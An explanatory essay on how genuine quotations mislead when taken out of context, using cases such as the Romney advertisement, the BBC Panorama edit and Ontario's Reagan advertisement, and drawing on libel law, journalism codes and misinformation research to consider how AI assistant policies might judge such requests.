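# When AI assistants are asked to spread genuine quotations out of context: deciding what counts as misuse

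## How real quotations can mislead, and what assistants are asked to do with them

An out-of-context quotation is a person's real words, presented so that readers take them to mean something the original does not support. Scholars also call this contextomy. Politicians use it against opponents, theatre managers use it to make bad reviews sound favourable, and propagandists have used it to stir up hatred. AI assistants, the chatbots that draft text on request, have reduced the work involved. A person with one clipped sentence can ask for two hundred posts built around it and have them within minutes. The company that runs the assistant, and anyone who writes its rules or checks whether they work, then has to decide whether the request is misuse.

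In an invented example, a town councillor says at a budget meeting, "I would close the library only if the alternative were closing the clinic." Someone gives an assistant the words "I would close the library", names the councillor and asks for a batch of posts based on them. The councillor did say those five words in that order, but without the condition, a remark about a forced choice looks like a plan to close the library.

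The encouraged reading of a message is what an ordinary reader is likely to conclude from it, in this case that the councillor wants the library shut. The warranted reading is what the full source and the available evidence support, in this case that the councillor would consider closing the library only to save the clinic.

### Genuine words and other kinds of bad quotation

A quotation can mislead in several ways, most of which involve getting the words or the speaker wrong. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations*, a catalogue on a website about errors of reasoning, distinguishes contextomies from fabricated quotations, genuine words credited to the wrong person, garbled wording and bad translation. The councillor's case would be a fabrication if the councillor had never mentioned the library, a false attribution if a colleague had spoken the sentence, and a misquotation if "would" had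 been changed to "will".

A search of the record can expose a fabricated quotation, but it will confirm the wording of a contextomy. Writers have long credited the lawyer Clarence Darrow with a line about the "bigotry" of teaching only one theory of origins, supposedly from the 1925 Scopes trial over the teaching of evolution. The trial transcript does not contain it, and the catalogue's author found no printed appearance before the late 1970s. In 1817 John Adams wrote to Thomas Jefferson that he had often been on the point of exclaiming that the world would be best with "no Religion in it", and critics of religion still quote the exclamation. The words are in the letter, but Adams put them in quotation marks and disowned them in the next two sentences, adding that a world without religion would be hell.

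Every quotation leaves something out, so omission alone isn't misuse. Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* acknowledges this and reserves the word "contextomy" for quotations whose meaning changes when the context is removed. The shorter the passage, the more its meaning depends on the surrounding text. The site describes two ways such quotations are used in arguments. One is the straw man, in which a speaker makes an opponent sound simplistic or extreme, as the library posts do to the councillor. The other is a false appeal to authority. The creationist Robert Kofahl quoted the science writer John Reader as writing that few fossil hominids had "held the stage for long", as if scientists had discarded the fossils. Reader's previous sentence shows he meant that few had long kept the title of oldest known human ancestor, because older fossils kept being found.

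People can mislead others with a real quotation without intending to. Ben Bradlee, editor of *The Washington Post*, once warned fellow panellists about what would happen "as soon as you say" to hell with the news. A 1990 book presented that sentiment as Bradlee's own, even though the newspaper column it cited had quoted him in full. Readers who trusted the book and repeated the line were spreading an out-of-context quotation in good faith. A user who pastes a clipped quotation into an assistant may be doing the same.

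### Where the word comes from

The word "contextomy" joins "context" to "-tomy", which means cutting, as in surgery. World Wide Words' *Contextomy*, an entry on a site about word origins, credits the American writer Milton Mayer with coining it in 1966. Mayer was describing Julius Streicher, whom Northern Arizona University's *Der Stürmer Archives* identify as the founder and editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Streicher printed passages from Jewish religious texts, shortened until they seemed to recommend greed, slavery and ritual murder. The word's exact origin is a little uncertain, because in Fallacy Files' *In the Mailbox* (2011) the site's author knew it only from a 1989 book by Paul Boller and John George and had never managed to trace where Mayer used it.

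Most later examples are milder. The promoters of a 2006 show built on recordings of Frank Sinatra advertised it with the phrase "Energy, razzmatazz and technical wizardry". According to World Wide Words, the *Observer*'s critic had written that "for all" those things the audience "had been short-changed". The promoters made this complaint look like praise by cutting three words from the start and a clause from the end.

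### The Romney advertisement of 2011

In November 2011 Mitt Romney, who was seeking the Republican nomination for president, released his campaign's first television advertisement, a 60-second attack on President Barack Obama's economic record. It used footage from a speech Obama gave in New Hampshire on 16 October 2008. Viewers heard Obama say, "If we keep talking about the economy, we're going to lose." *Mitt Romney's first ad has Democrats crying foul* (Memoli, 2011) reported that Obama had introduced those words with "Senator McCain's campaign actually said, and I quote". He was quoting an unnamed adviser to John McCain, his Republican opponent, to mock him. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Mitt Romney TV ad*, the clip appeared to show Obama admitting that his own stewardship of the economy was failing.

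Romney's side offered more than one defence. A senior adviser in New Hampshire argued that the quotation was literally accurate: "He did say the words. That's his voice." The source for that remark, the Center for American Progress Action Fund's *(Mitts)Truth in Advertising*, is hostile to Romney. Romney told reporters that there had been "no hidden effort" to mislead, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported. His campaign had included the full quotation in its press release, in which the communications director, Gail Gitcho, argued that Obama had once mocked McCain for avoiding the economy and was now avoiding it himself.

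That is a fair argument, and the campaign could have made it with the whole sentence. Reporters saw the press release, but television viewers did not. Experiments by the communication researcher Matthew McGlone suggest that even people who later see the full quotation keep some of the false impression.

The fact-checkers reached different conclusions. PolitiFact gave the advertisement its worst rating, "Pants on Fire". Jackson and Robertson (2011), in *Romney's Ad 'Deceitful & Dishonest'?*, written for FactCheck.org, left readers to decide whether the edit was a trick or a failed attempt at irony. They noted that a graphic had dated Obama's remarks to 2008, although it appeared 23 seconds before the disputed line. They also thought few viewers would remember that Obama had been mocking McCain, so their doubt was mainly about the campaign's motive. A reviewer at an AI company will often have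 the same doubt about motive and less evidence to resolve it.

### Three kinds of request

Mass variation means producing many differently worded posts or messages around the same quotation. A user might ask for eighty posts using the councillor's five words, some angry and some sorrowful, some in the voice of a parent and some in the voice of a pensioner. These posts can make one person's work pass for the opinion of a neighbourhood. A library supporters' group that quotes the councillor's whole sentence might also want eighty versions, with short ones for text messages, longer ones for newsletters and a few in other languages. The number of posts doesn't distinguish these users. It helps more to know whether the quotation is complete and whose names the posts will appear under, but the request may not include either detail.

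A selective compilation is a collection of genuine quotations chosen so that together they give a false picture of what the speaker thinks or usually says, though each can be complete and accurate. Suppose the councillor has defended the library in thirty speeches and complained about its heating bill in four, and a user wants a page headed "What the councillor says about our library" that quotes only the four. The sociologist Werner Cohn described a similar case to the website Fallacy Files. In his example, a writer portrays the Mafia as a persecuted group by listing true instances of police brutality against its members without mentioning its crimes. The site's author agreed that this was a fault but preferred to call it one-sidedness, keeping "contextomy" for single quotations. He also thought it among the most insidious forms of propaganda, because readers without other sources may not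 be able to tell that anything is missing.

Plenty of honest work also uses material selectively. A campaign group's dossier on a politician's voting record picks out the votes its members care about, and a press review picks out the passages on one subject. Readers won't mistake either for a complete portrait if the heading makes clear what the compiler was looking for. Satire can be honest in this way too. The liberal site ThinkProgress responded to Romney's advertisement by stringing together clips of him saying lines such as "Let us just raise your taxes some more", and explained that it was applying his campaign's own standard of accuracy. The explanation made the compilation a joke about misleading editing, and anyone who reposted the clips without it would have been spreading misleadingly edited quotations.

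Recontextualization means placing a genuine quotation beside a different event, date, question or audience from the original. The quotation may be complete. For example, a user could take the councillor's whole sentence, spoken in a year when the clinic was at risk, and put it under a photograph of the library locked for repairs. Romney's team both cut Obama's words and moved them, so that a 2008 remark about McCain's campaign seemed in 2011 to be about Obama's own. Obama's campaign had done something comparable to McCain in 2008. One of its advertisements showed McCain saying that he did not believe the country was headed into a recession, followed by voters describing their troubles in the present tense. McCain had made the remark at a debate in January, seven months earlier, and the advertisement showed the date in small print in a corner of the screen.

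Historical comparison is an honest way to reuse an old quotation. Setting what a politician promised three years ago beside what the same politician did last week is one of the main ways voters learn of a broken promise, and it requires taking the quotation out of its original context. A clearly visible date helps a great deal to keep the comparison fair.

### Why a rule is hard to write

A usage policy is the set of rules that customers must follow when they use an AI company's products. A behaviour specification is a company's published statement of how its model should respond, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A company could address out-of-context quotations in either document, or leave them to its broader rules on deception.

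The large companies already have a broader rule on influence operations, which are organized efforts to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind them. A consultancy that posts the councillor's clipped words from the accounts of eighty invented residents is running an influence operation, but a single resident who posts them under their own name is not, even though each post misleads its readers equally.

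A company that forbids only false statements may well end up allowing the library posts. The councillor did say the words, as Romney's adviser would have pointed out, and a careful user can avoid adding anything untrue. A ban on misleading content would cover the posts, but someone would then have to judge what misleads, and two recent disputes over edited speeches show how far such judgements can diverge.

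In October 2024 the BBC broadcast a documentary with a twelve-second clip of the speech Donald Trump gave on 6 January 2021, before the storming of the US Capitol. Turley (2026), in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, compared the clip with the transcript. The editors had joined a line about walking to the Capitol to a line about fighting "like hell" that came 55 minutes later. In the original, Trump followed the first line by talking about cheering on members of Congress, and elsewhere he told supporters to make their voices heard "peacefully and patriotically". The BBC retracted the edit and accepted that it had given the "mistaken impression that President Trump had made a direct call for violent action" (PBS, *BBC apologizes to Trump over misleading edit*).

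Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the defamation claim go forward without ruling on its merits, according to Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). On 1 December the BBC's lawyers argued that the clip's implications "are true or substantially true", as Raw Story's *BBC reverses course against Trump with bold claim in huge court battle* (2026) reported. A publisher can thus admit that an edit misrepresents a speech and still maintain that it left viewers with a correct view of the speaker. Anyone writing a rule about misleading quotations would have to decide whether to judge an edit by how it represents the speech or by the view of the speaker it gives.

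In October 2025, the government of Ontario also edited a president's words, making a one-minute advertisement from a 1987 radio address in which Ronald Reagan criticized tariffs. The advertisement reordered his sentences and left out that he was explaining new duties on some Japanese products. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation complained that it misrepresented the address, and Trump called it fake. FactCheck.org concluded in *Reagan's Words on Tariffs* (2025) that the editing had not altered Reagan's sentiments. In *Fact-check*, written for PolitiFact, Sherman and Jacobson (2025) rated the foundation's complaint "Mostly False" because Reagan had presented the Japanese duties as an exception and spent most of the address arguing for free trade. A ban on splicing, or on leaving out relevant context, would have blocked this advertisement, although both fact-checkers thought it was true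 to its source.

Under any rule, a company's reviewers and its model will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or wrong refusal, is declining or restricting a legitimate request, such as the supporters' group's eighty honest messages. A false negative, or missed misuse, is helping with a request that the assistant should have declined or changed. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of requests of a given kind that are misuse. If nearly everyone who asks for eighty versions of a post is a volunteer or a shopkeeper, a reviewer who treats the number as a warning sign will mostly stop honest work.

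## How to tell whether a genuine quotation misleads

People embarrassed by their own words often complain that they were quoted out of context. Every quotation leaves something out, so the complaint is almost always true, but it does little to show whether the quotation misleads.

An American libel case includes a good example of a harmless cut. The journalist Janet Malcolm quoted Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, as saying he had taken Moussaieff as his middle name because "it sounded better". On tape, Masson had given a much longer explanation. His grandfather had dropped the name in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson "just liked" it and saw it as a return to his roots, though his wife at the time had objected that nobody could pronounce it. Malcolm changed the wording and left out most of the story. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), still found no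 material difference, because readers got his main point, that he had taken back an abandoned family name.

### Comparing the two readings

A more useful test compares the warranted reading of a quotation with the encouraged reading. A reviewer can do this in five steps:

1. Find the full source.
2. Write down the warranted reading in a sentence.
3. Write down the encouraged reading in a sentence.
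4. Compare the two sentences.
5. Put the missing words back and ask whether a reasonable reader would now reach a different conclusion.

How much of the source the reviewer should read depends on the quotation. John Adams disowned his outburst about religion in the two sentences after it, while Obama named McCain's campaign just before the words that Romney's advertisement used. At a minimum, the reviewer needs the passage in which the speaker finishes the thought, the question the speaker was answering, the date and the audience. For a selective compilation, the source is the speaker's whole record on the subject. If nobody can find the source, the reviewer should record the warranted reading as unknown instead of guessing.

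It probably helps to write down the warranted reading of the speech before looking at the post, because the post may influence how one reads the speech. When a source is ambiguous, the warranted reading is that the speaker's meaning is unclear, and a cut that leaves only one possible meaning has changed what the source conveys.

The encouraged reading is what an ordinary reader who won't look up the speech would take from the whole message, including its headline, picture and date. Even when the councillor's sentence about the library and the clinic is quoted in full, it can mislead if it appears under a photograph of a locked library.

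The two sentences differ greatly for the five-word version of the councillor's remark, but other cuts produce smaller differences. Suppose the councillor had added, "and I'd hate doing it", and a post quoted everything except those words. Its readers would miss the councillor's reluctance but would still understand the choice. Putting the missing words back helps to separate these cases because it draws attention to what readers would conclude rather than to how much the writer cut.

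The information that has to be restored varies. For a recontextualized quotation, it is the original date or event, and for two joined clips, it is the gap between them. For the page that quotes the councillor complaining four times about the library's heating bill, it is the thirty speeches in which the councillor defended the library.

### A dataset built on the same comparison

The terms "encouraged" and "warranted" have a counterpart in research on misinformation. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, a study from Kingston University London published in August, defined misleadingness as the extent to which the interpretation a message encourages diverges from the one that the relevant evidence and context warrant. By this definition, a message can mislead whether or not its individual statements are literally true. Yi's opening example is a post with accurate figures for poverty under Trump and Biden.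 It encourages readers to credit one president's policies and blame the other's, while giving too little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that affected the numbers.

Yi sorted misleading messages by the main mechanism at work in each:

| Mechanism | What it covers | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | A conclusion that the evidence does not support, even if the facts are right | 509 | 24.8% |
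| Exaggeration or quantitative distortion | Overstated size, frequency, certainty or severity | 468 | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | Missing qualifications or contrary evidence, or one-sided choice of evidence | 361 | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | Invented content, or a technical change that alters the meaning | 330 | 16.1% |
| Miscontextualisation | Authentic content with the wrong time, place, event or conversation | 230 | 11.2% |
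| Misattribution | Words or actions credited to the wrong person or organisation | 154 | 7.5% |

Most out-of-context quotations and selective compilations would count as omission, and recontextualized quotations as miscontextualisation. Those two groups make up 28.8% of the items, well above the share for fabrication or alteration. But an editor who joins two distant parts of a speech both leaves something out and alters the recording, so a case like the BBC's could count as either omission or alteration. The items also include claims of every sort, and many contain no quotation.

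Yi drew the collection's 2,216 items, dated 2019 to 2025, from Fact-Check Insights, a database of more than 260,000 fact-checks. PolitiFact had checked nearly half of them and FactCheck.org about a quarter. For each item, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol extracted evidence from the fact-checkers' article and any original source that Yi could recover. A model also produced the initial labels, which human annotators compared with the evidence, and an adjudicator settled the difficult cases. Annotators checked 774 items a second time and 323 a third time. Yi gives no rate of agreement between annotators, who were correcting a model's labels rather than labelling from scratch. The warranted readings also rest on the fact-checkers' analysis, so any error in it could carry over.

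The percentages in the table exclude 101 items with insufficient evidence and 63 that turned out not to be misleading. The second number is small because fact-checkers pick claims that already look doubtful. Yi acknowledges this bias, which means the dataset can't show how common misleading quotations are in ordinary conversation, let alone in requests to an AI assistant. It does show that professionals who investigate doubtful claims often find authentic material with something missing or in the wrong place.

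Yi also reports that the encouraged and warranted readings matched in all but one of the non-misleading items. This is weaker support for the definition than it might seem, because annotators had compared the same two readings when they chose the label. The motive labels have a similar problem: annotators labelled 73.1% of the misleading items "distortive" in intent, but they inferred the intent from the message itself, and the study defines distortive communication partly by its misleading presentation. A reviewer deciding whether a quotation misleads does better to leave motive out of the comparison. When Yi gave AI models a claim and a short account of its setting, they could usually state the encouraged reading but were much less reliable at naming the mechanism.

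### What courts ask

Masson sued over quotations in an article that Malcolm published in *The New Yorker* in 1983 and later turned into a book. The quotations did not match the tapes of more than 40 hours of interviews. He wanted any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar or syntax to count as a knowing falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this rule because reporters nearly always tidy speech, and the justices could think of no way to separate tidying from other changes except by the meaning a reasonable reader would take. They held that a deliberate alteration amounts to knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning. They relied on an older idea in libel law that a statement is false if it would affect the reader's mind differently from the truth. One way to apply this test to a quotation is to restore the missing words and see whether a reader would understand it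 differently.

The dispute over one of the six passages was largely about a cut. Kurt Eissler, who ran the Sigmund Freud Archives, had pressed Masson to keep quiet about being fired. In Malcolm's version, Eissler says that silence would be "the honorable thing to do", and Masson comments that Eissler "had the wrong man". The remark makes Masson sound like someone who won't act honourably. On the tape, however, Eissler had also told Masson that he would save face and might get his job back in a few years. With those words restored, Masson is turning down an inducement. The Court thought this difference material and decided that a jury could find the same of four other passages, but not of the one about the name change.

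The justices did not decide that Malcolm had libelled anyone. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires.

Justice Byron White, joined by Antonin Scalia, objected to the majority's test. He argued that a reporter who knowingly puts quotation marks around words the speaker never said has told a falsehood, whether or not the meaning changes. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." His criticism is reasonable for invented wording, and a newsroom might well prefer his rule because it is easier to apply. But his rule would not cover the library posts, in which every word is the councillor's. The majority noted that even an exact quotation can distort a speaker's meaning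 when it is out of context, and only a test based on meaning can identify that kind of distortion.

The ruling is also relevant to people who feel sure they know what a speaker really thinks. The lower court had excused altered quotations that were a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. The Supreme Court allowed writers that freedom when they describe an ambiguous source in their own words, but not when they use quotation marks, because readers take those to mean that the words are the speaker's own. A resident who believes the councillor secretly wants the library gone may argue that from the voting record, but may not use a quotation to make the councillor appear to confess it.

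When the words are genuine, American lawyers usually speak of defamation by implication. The BBC's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss with Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed in response to Trump's suit, sets out the doctrine from the case law. A publisher can defame someone with literally true statements by placing facts side by side so that they suggest a false connection, or by leaving facts out. A public figure who sues must also show that the publisher knew the implied meaning was false, and either intended to convey that meaning or knew of it and was reckless.

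These requirements about the publisher's state of mind protect reporting on powerful people, who could otherwise ruin a newspaper over an honest mistake. A company deciding whether its assistant should help with a post can consider what the post would lead readers to believe without first proving what the user knew, because it isn't awarding damages. Libel law is also too narrow for this purpose, because it covers only falsehoods that damage someone's reputation. The promoters who turned a critic's complaint about the Sinatra show into praise misled ticket buyers, but the critic probably had little basis for a libel suit.

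### What journalists ask

Professional codes are closer to what a reviewer needs, because they are meant to protect readers as well as the person quoted. The Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters never to deliberately distort facts or context. The Associated Press is stricter than the Supreme Court about wording and does not let its writers alter a quotation, even to correct grammar. Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, expects programme makers to represent people's contributions fairly when editing them.

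A broadcaster can still shorten a speech. It can mark the join between two clips with a flash of white, cut away to the crowd, or have a reporter say that the second remark came later. Turley, a law professor who thinks Trump's case against the BBC is sound, says that ethical journalists abhor joining lines from different parts of a tape as if the speaker had said them together. That describes hidden splices well, though they don't always change the speaker's meaning.

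Some newsroom rules shouldn't apply to everyone. Journalists accept a code as part of the job, and they have editors to help them. A pensioner who quotes a councillor in a post about the library hasn't agreed to a code, and may correct the councillor's grammar without misleading anyone. But anyone who quotes another person has a duty to preserve the speaker's meaning.

### The Panorama edit

*Panorama*, the BBC's current affairs programme, aired the clip that joined two lines of Trump's speech. The dispute over it broke out a year later, in November 2025, when the BBC apologized and its director-general and head of news resigned.

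The full speech lasted more than 70 minutes. According to Mustafa's (2026) case summary, *Trump v. British Broadcasting Corporation*, Trump said the line about fighting at 1:07 p.m., in a passage about the election result, after saying that something was "really wrong".

Even careful accounts can misplace a line. Turley puts Trump's remark about marching "peacefully and patriotically" less than a minute after the line about fighting, but in published transcripts it comes near the start of the speech, shortly after the first line about walking to the Capitol. In a passage more helpful to the BBC, moments after saying "fight like hell", Trump again told the crowd to walk down Pennsylvania Avenue to the Capitol, this time to give weak Republicans the "pride and boldness" they needed. An editor who wanted to show Trump moving from talk of fighting to talk of marching could have played that passage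 uncut.

The warranted reading is that Trump told supporters to march to the Capitol and make themselves heard peacefully, and that he also used heated language about fighting over the election. The edit fails the test because a viewer of the clip would conclude that he told them, in one continuous statement, to go there and fight. *Panorama* then showed the violence at the Capitol, which made that conclusion even more natural. If the editors had kept the words about cheering on members of Congress, or marked the gap of nearly 55 minutes, the clip would not have seemed to contain a direct instruction to go to the Capitol and fight.

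The BBC said in its motion that the editors wanted to show how Trump's supporters received the speech. It noted that more than 100 people facing charges over the riot had told courts they took his remarks as a call to action. That is serious evidence about the speech's effect, and the programme could have reported it. But the programme also presented the clip as what Trump said, so the clip's accuracy has to be judged against the transcript, even if the conclusion about the riot is true.

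The BBC also argued that viewers should judge the clip as part of an hour-long film that included long interviews with Trump's supporters. Courts read a publication as a whole, and so should a reviewer. But viewers would not learn from sympathetic interviews elsewhere in the film that the editors had joined two separate remarks.

*Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (Rutz and Bonavita, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge allowed the BBC to investigate how people had interpreted the speech but not to reargue the riot itself. Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) quotes Judge Jeffrey Kuntz's November ruling, which let the defamation claim go forward. The BBC had called the cut "ordinary editing" to condense the speech into twelve seconds. Kuntz was "not persuaded" and called it "not trimming around the edges but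 creating something different". He also thought the edit itself could make it plausible that the BBC had acted with knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth.

Trump still has to prove that state of mind and show that the programme caused him actual damage. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Trump (2025) calls the broadcast a "brazen attempt" to influence the election, while the BBC says it gave the false impression unintentionally. A jury may have to choose between these accounts, but a reviewer can conclude that the clip misled viewers whichever is true.

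### The Reagan advertisement

Ontario's advertisement is harder to judge, although its editors also moved sentences around. Reagan's original radio address, given on 25 April 1987, lasted about five minutes. He had imposed the duties on Japanese products because Japan had not enforced an agreement on semiconductors, and he said he was "loath" to take such steps. He argued against tariffs in general, using the Great Depression as a warning, and closed by attacking a trade bill in Congress.

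The advertisement begins with Reagan's remark that tariffs look patriotic and sometimes work for a short while. It then quotes his statement that trade barriers hurt "every American worker and consumer", which he had made earlier, while explaining his reluctance over the Japanese duties. The last line, that America's jobs and growth are at stake, comes from his warning about the bill.

After the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation complained, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada and said that Reagan loved tariffs, and Ontario withdrew the advertisement. The foundation's complaint has some merit, because a viewer who heard only the advertisement might think Reagan opposed tariffs in all circumstances. The closing line is also a problem. Reagan objected to the bill partly because it would restrict a president's options in trade negotiations, but Ontario used his warning against a president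 who was exercising those options.

But Reagan called that same bill "just another form of protectionism", so the closing line was a warning against protectionism in 1987 as well. Restoring the passage about Japan supports the fact-checkers who found the edit faithful, because a viewer would learn that Reagan had reluctantly made an exception for a particular dispute and would still conclude that he thought tariffs were damaging in the long run.

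Much of the disagreement comes from how each side describes what the advertisement encouraged viewers to conclude. The edit is fair if they were likely to conclude that Reagan opposed tariffs as a general policy, but misleading if they were likely to conclude that he never imposed any. The first seems more likely, since the advertisement makes a general argument and no claim about his record, but someone could check by asking people who had seen only the advertisement what they took from it. Some viewers may also have concluded that Reagan would have opposed Trump's tariffs in particular. Even the full 1987 speech could not establish that, because Reagan died in 2004 and his view of those tariffs can only be inferred.

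Ontario could have added a caption saying that Reagan had recently placed duties on some Japanese goods. That would have addressed much of the foundation's complaint without weakening Ontario's argument.

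## What misleading quotations do to audiences, and what repetition adds

The case for treating these requests as misuse depends partly on how the finished posts affect readers. Psychologists have studied how people react to distorted quotations and to true but misleading statements. They know much less about what happens when someone publishes two hundred versions of a misleading quotation instead of one.

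### When the missing words come later

Matthew McGlone published two papers on contextomy in 2005, *Quoted Out of Context* and *Contextomy*. He found that a distorted excerpt can influence how people read a quotation even after someone restores its context.

Suppose a resident of the councillor's town sees the whole sentence about the library and the clinic first. That resident reads it as a remark about a forced choice. Another resident, who has spent a week believing that the councillor wants the library shut, may read the same sentence as an admission with an excuse.

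This makes it harder to correct an out-of-context quotation. Restoring the missing words works better as a test for a reviewer than as a remedy for an audience, because the audience has already seen the post. If a correction only reprints the transcript, those readers will interpret it through the impression they already have. It probably helps to state outright which interpretation the full context supports.

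Corrections still do a lot of good. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the influence remaining after correction was small on average, a correlation of 0.05, where zero would mean that none remained. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times beforehand, or when the correction came late. A clipped quotation is likely to have a credible source, since it seems to come from the speaker, and a large batch of posts could mean that people see it several times before it is corrected. But this research is mostly about false statements, so the figure may not apply to genuine quotations.

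### Misleading people with the truth

Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who said in a January 1998 interview that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months before, so the present tense made the statement true. Someone who posts the councillor's five words is also paltering if they know about the rest of the sentence.

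Rogers and colleagues tested the effect in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students played the owner of a piece of land, which was worth far more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. Each negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers and did plan commercial development. When the student asked, some buyers admitted this, others lied that they would build homes, and the rest paltered, for example by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Afterwards the students wrote down the lowest price they would accept, and then learned the truth.

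| | Honest answer | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the student would accept | $53.6 million | $46.5 million | $45.2 million |
| Students who believed the plan was commercial | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer deceived the students about as well as the lie, and the small differences were not statistically significant. When the students learned the truth, their willingness to negotiate with the same buyer again fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had misled them with a true answer or lied. An online version with 155 people gave similar results. Asked how unethical each answer was, participants rated the misleading one 4.3 out of 7 and the lie 4.6, a difference that could easily be chance.

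In two further experiments, people who paltered rated their behaviour as more moral than the people they had deceived rated it. In another, 550 people played the role of someone selling a car that had twice failed to start. Each could tell a buyer the truth or send one misleading reply, which for some participants was a lie that the car had never had problems and for others was a true remark about it starting in freezing weather. Of those offered the true remark, 71% sent it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the lie gave a better chance of a sale (80% against 60%). No one chose directly between the lie and the palter, but the result suggests that some people who would never ask an assistant to invent a quotation would be comfortable asking it to use a clipped one.

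One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. In the Many Co-Authors project, her collaborators declare who collected the data for their joint papers. In the project's entry on this paper, *Living #49*, three of the four other authors state that Gino had no part in collecting data for the six main experiments, and the fourth does not know. She was involved in a survey of 184 managers, but none of the findings described above depends on it. In that survey, 52% of the managers said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. Todd Rogers has posted the survey data.

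The buyer in the negotiation made misleading statements about himself and lost the student's trust when the truth came out. The library posts differ because readers of the clipped quotation who never learn the truth will think worse of the councillor, who has done nothing to mislead them.

### Accurate stories and vaccine reluctance

Laboratory studies can't show how much misleading but accurate material matters across a whole population. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to estimate this in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (*Science*, 2024). They defined a story's impact as the number of people who see it multiplied by how much seeing it changes a person's mind.

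To measure persuasion, the researchers showed people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked about their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021, and weighted each prediction by the link's views. According to *Study*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, headlines containing false claims lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But Facebook users saw links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation only 8.7 million times, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links.

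The flagged links received 8.7 million views among about 233 million American users, or roughly one view for every 27 people. Dividing 1.5 points by 27 gives about 0.06, close to the published estimate of 0.05 points per user. Stories that fact-checkers had not flagged but that implied vaccines were harmful were each less persuasive. Because people saw them hundreds of millions of times, their estimated effect was 2.28 points per user, 46 times that of the flagged links.

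The most striking case was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. More than 50 million people saw it, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The story was accurate, but many readers probably took the headline to mean that the vaccine was dangerous, when it showed only that officials were investigating one death.

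The 46-fold figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers tested only 130 headlines and predicted the effect of the other links from their content. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* reports that the best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied a health risk. If other features also matter, the predictions could be wrong for many links. Survey participants also had to look at each headline, while many people on Facebook scroll past, and they reported only whether they intended to get vaccinated, which may differ from what they do. Multiplying each link's effect by its views assumes that a person's tenth discouraging story has as much effect as the first.

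Facebook also reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had marked as false, which may explain part of the gap in views. The researchers estimated that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. MIT Sloan (2024) noted that this estimate came from an exploratory analysis, and Allen called it a back-of-the-envelope figure, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

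Even allowing for a lot of error, the study is good evidence against a rule that checks only for false statements. It is weaker evidence about quotations, which it did not study separately. It also gives little support to the idea that the damage comes from producing more versions, since the *Tribune* story had one headline and an enormous audience.

### Repeating one claim

The simplest way volume might add to the harm is through repetition. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, combined dozens of studies and found an average effect of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is moderate by the standards of psychology.

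The first repetition of a statement raises its perceived truth more than any later one. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. Truth ratings kept rising, but by less each time, along a roughly logarithmic curve. On such a curve, going from one exposure to two adds as much as going from twenty to forty. If the same few hundred residents see all two hundred library posts, most of the later posts will add very little.

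It is also unclear which belief the repetition would strengthen. A resident who keeps seeing "I would close the library" may become surer that the councillor said it, which is true. The harm comes from believing that the councillor wants the library closed. Repetition could well strengthen that belief too, especially if every post spells it out, but experiments with trivia don't test this because trivia statements have only one meaning.

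### Seeming like many people

Volume seems to do more serious harm when the posts are written as if by many different people, because they then mislead readers about public opinion as well as about the councillor.

People are poor at discounting repetition from a single source. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), participants read opinions from members of a group and estimated how many others in it agreed. Their estimates rose most when three different people expressed the same opinion, but also rose when one person expressed it three times, even though participants could see that it was the same person. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on the same original source as when the articles relied on different ones.

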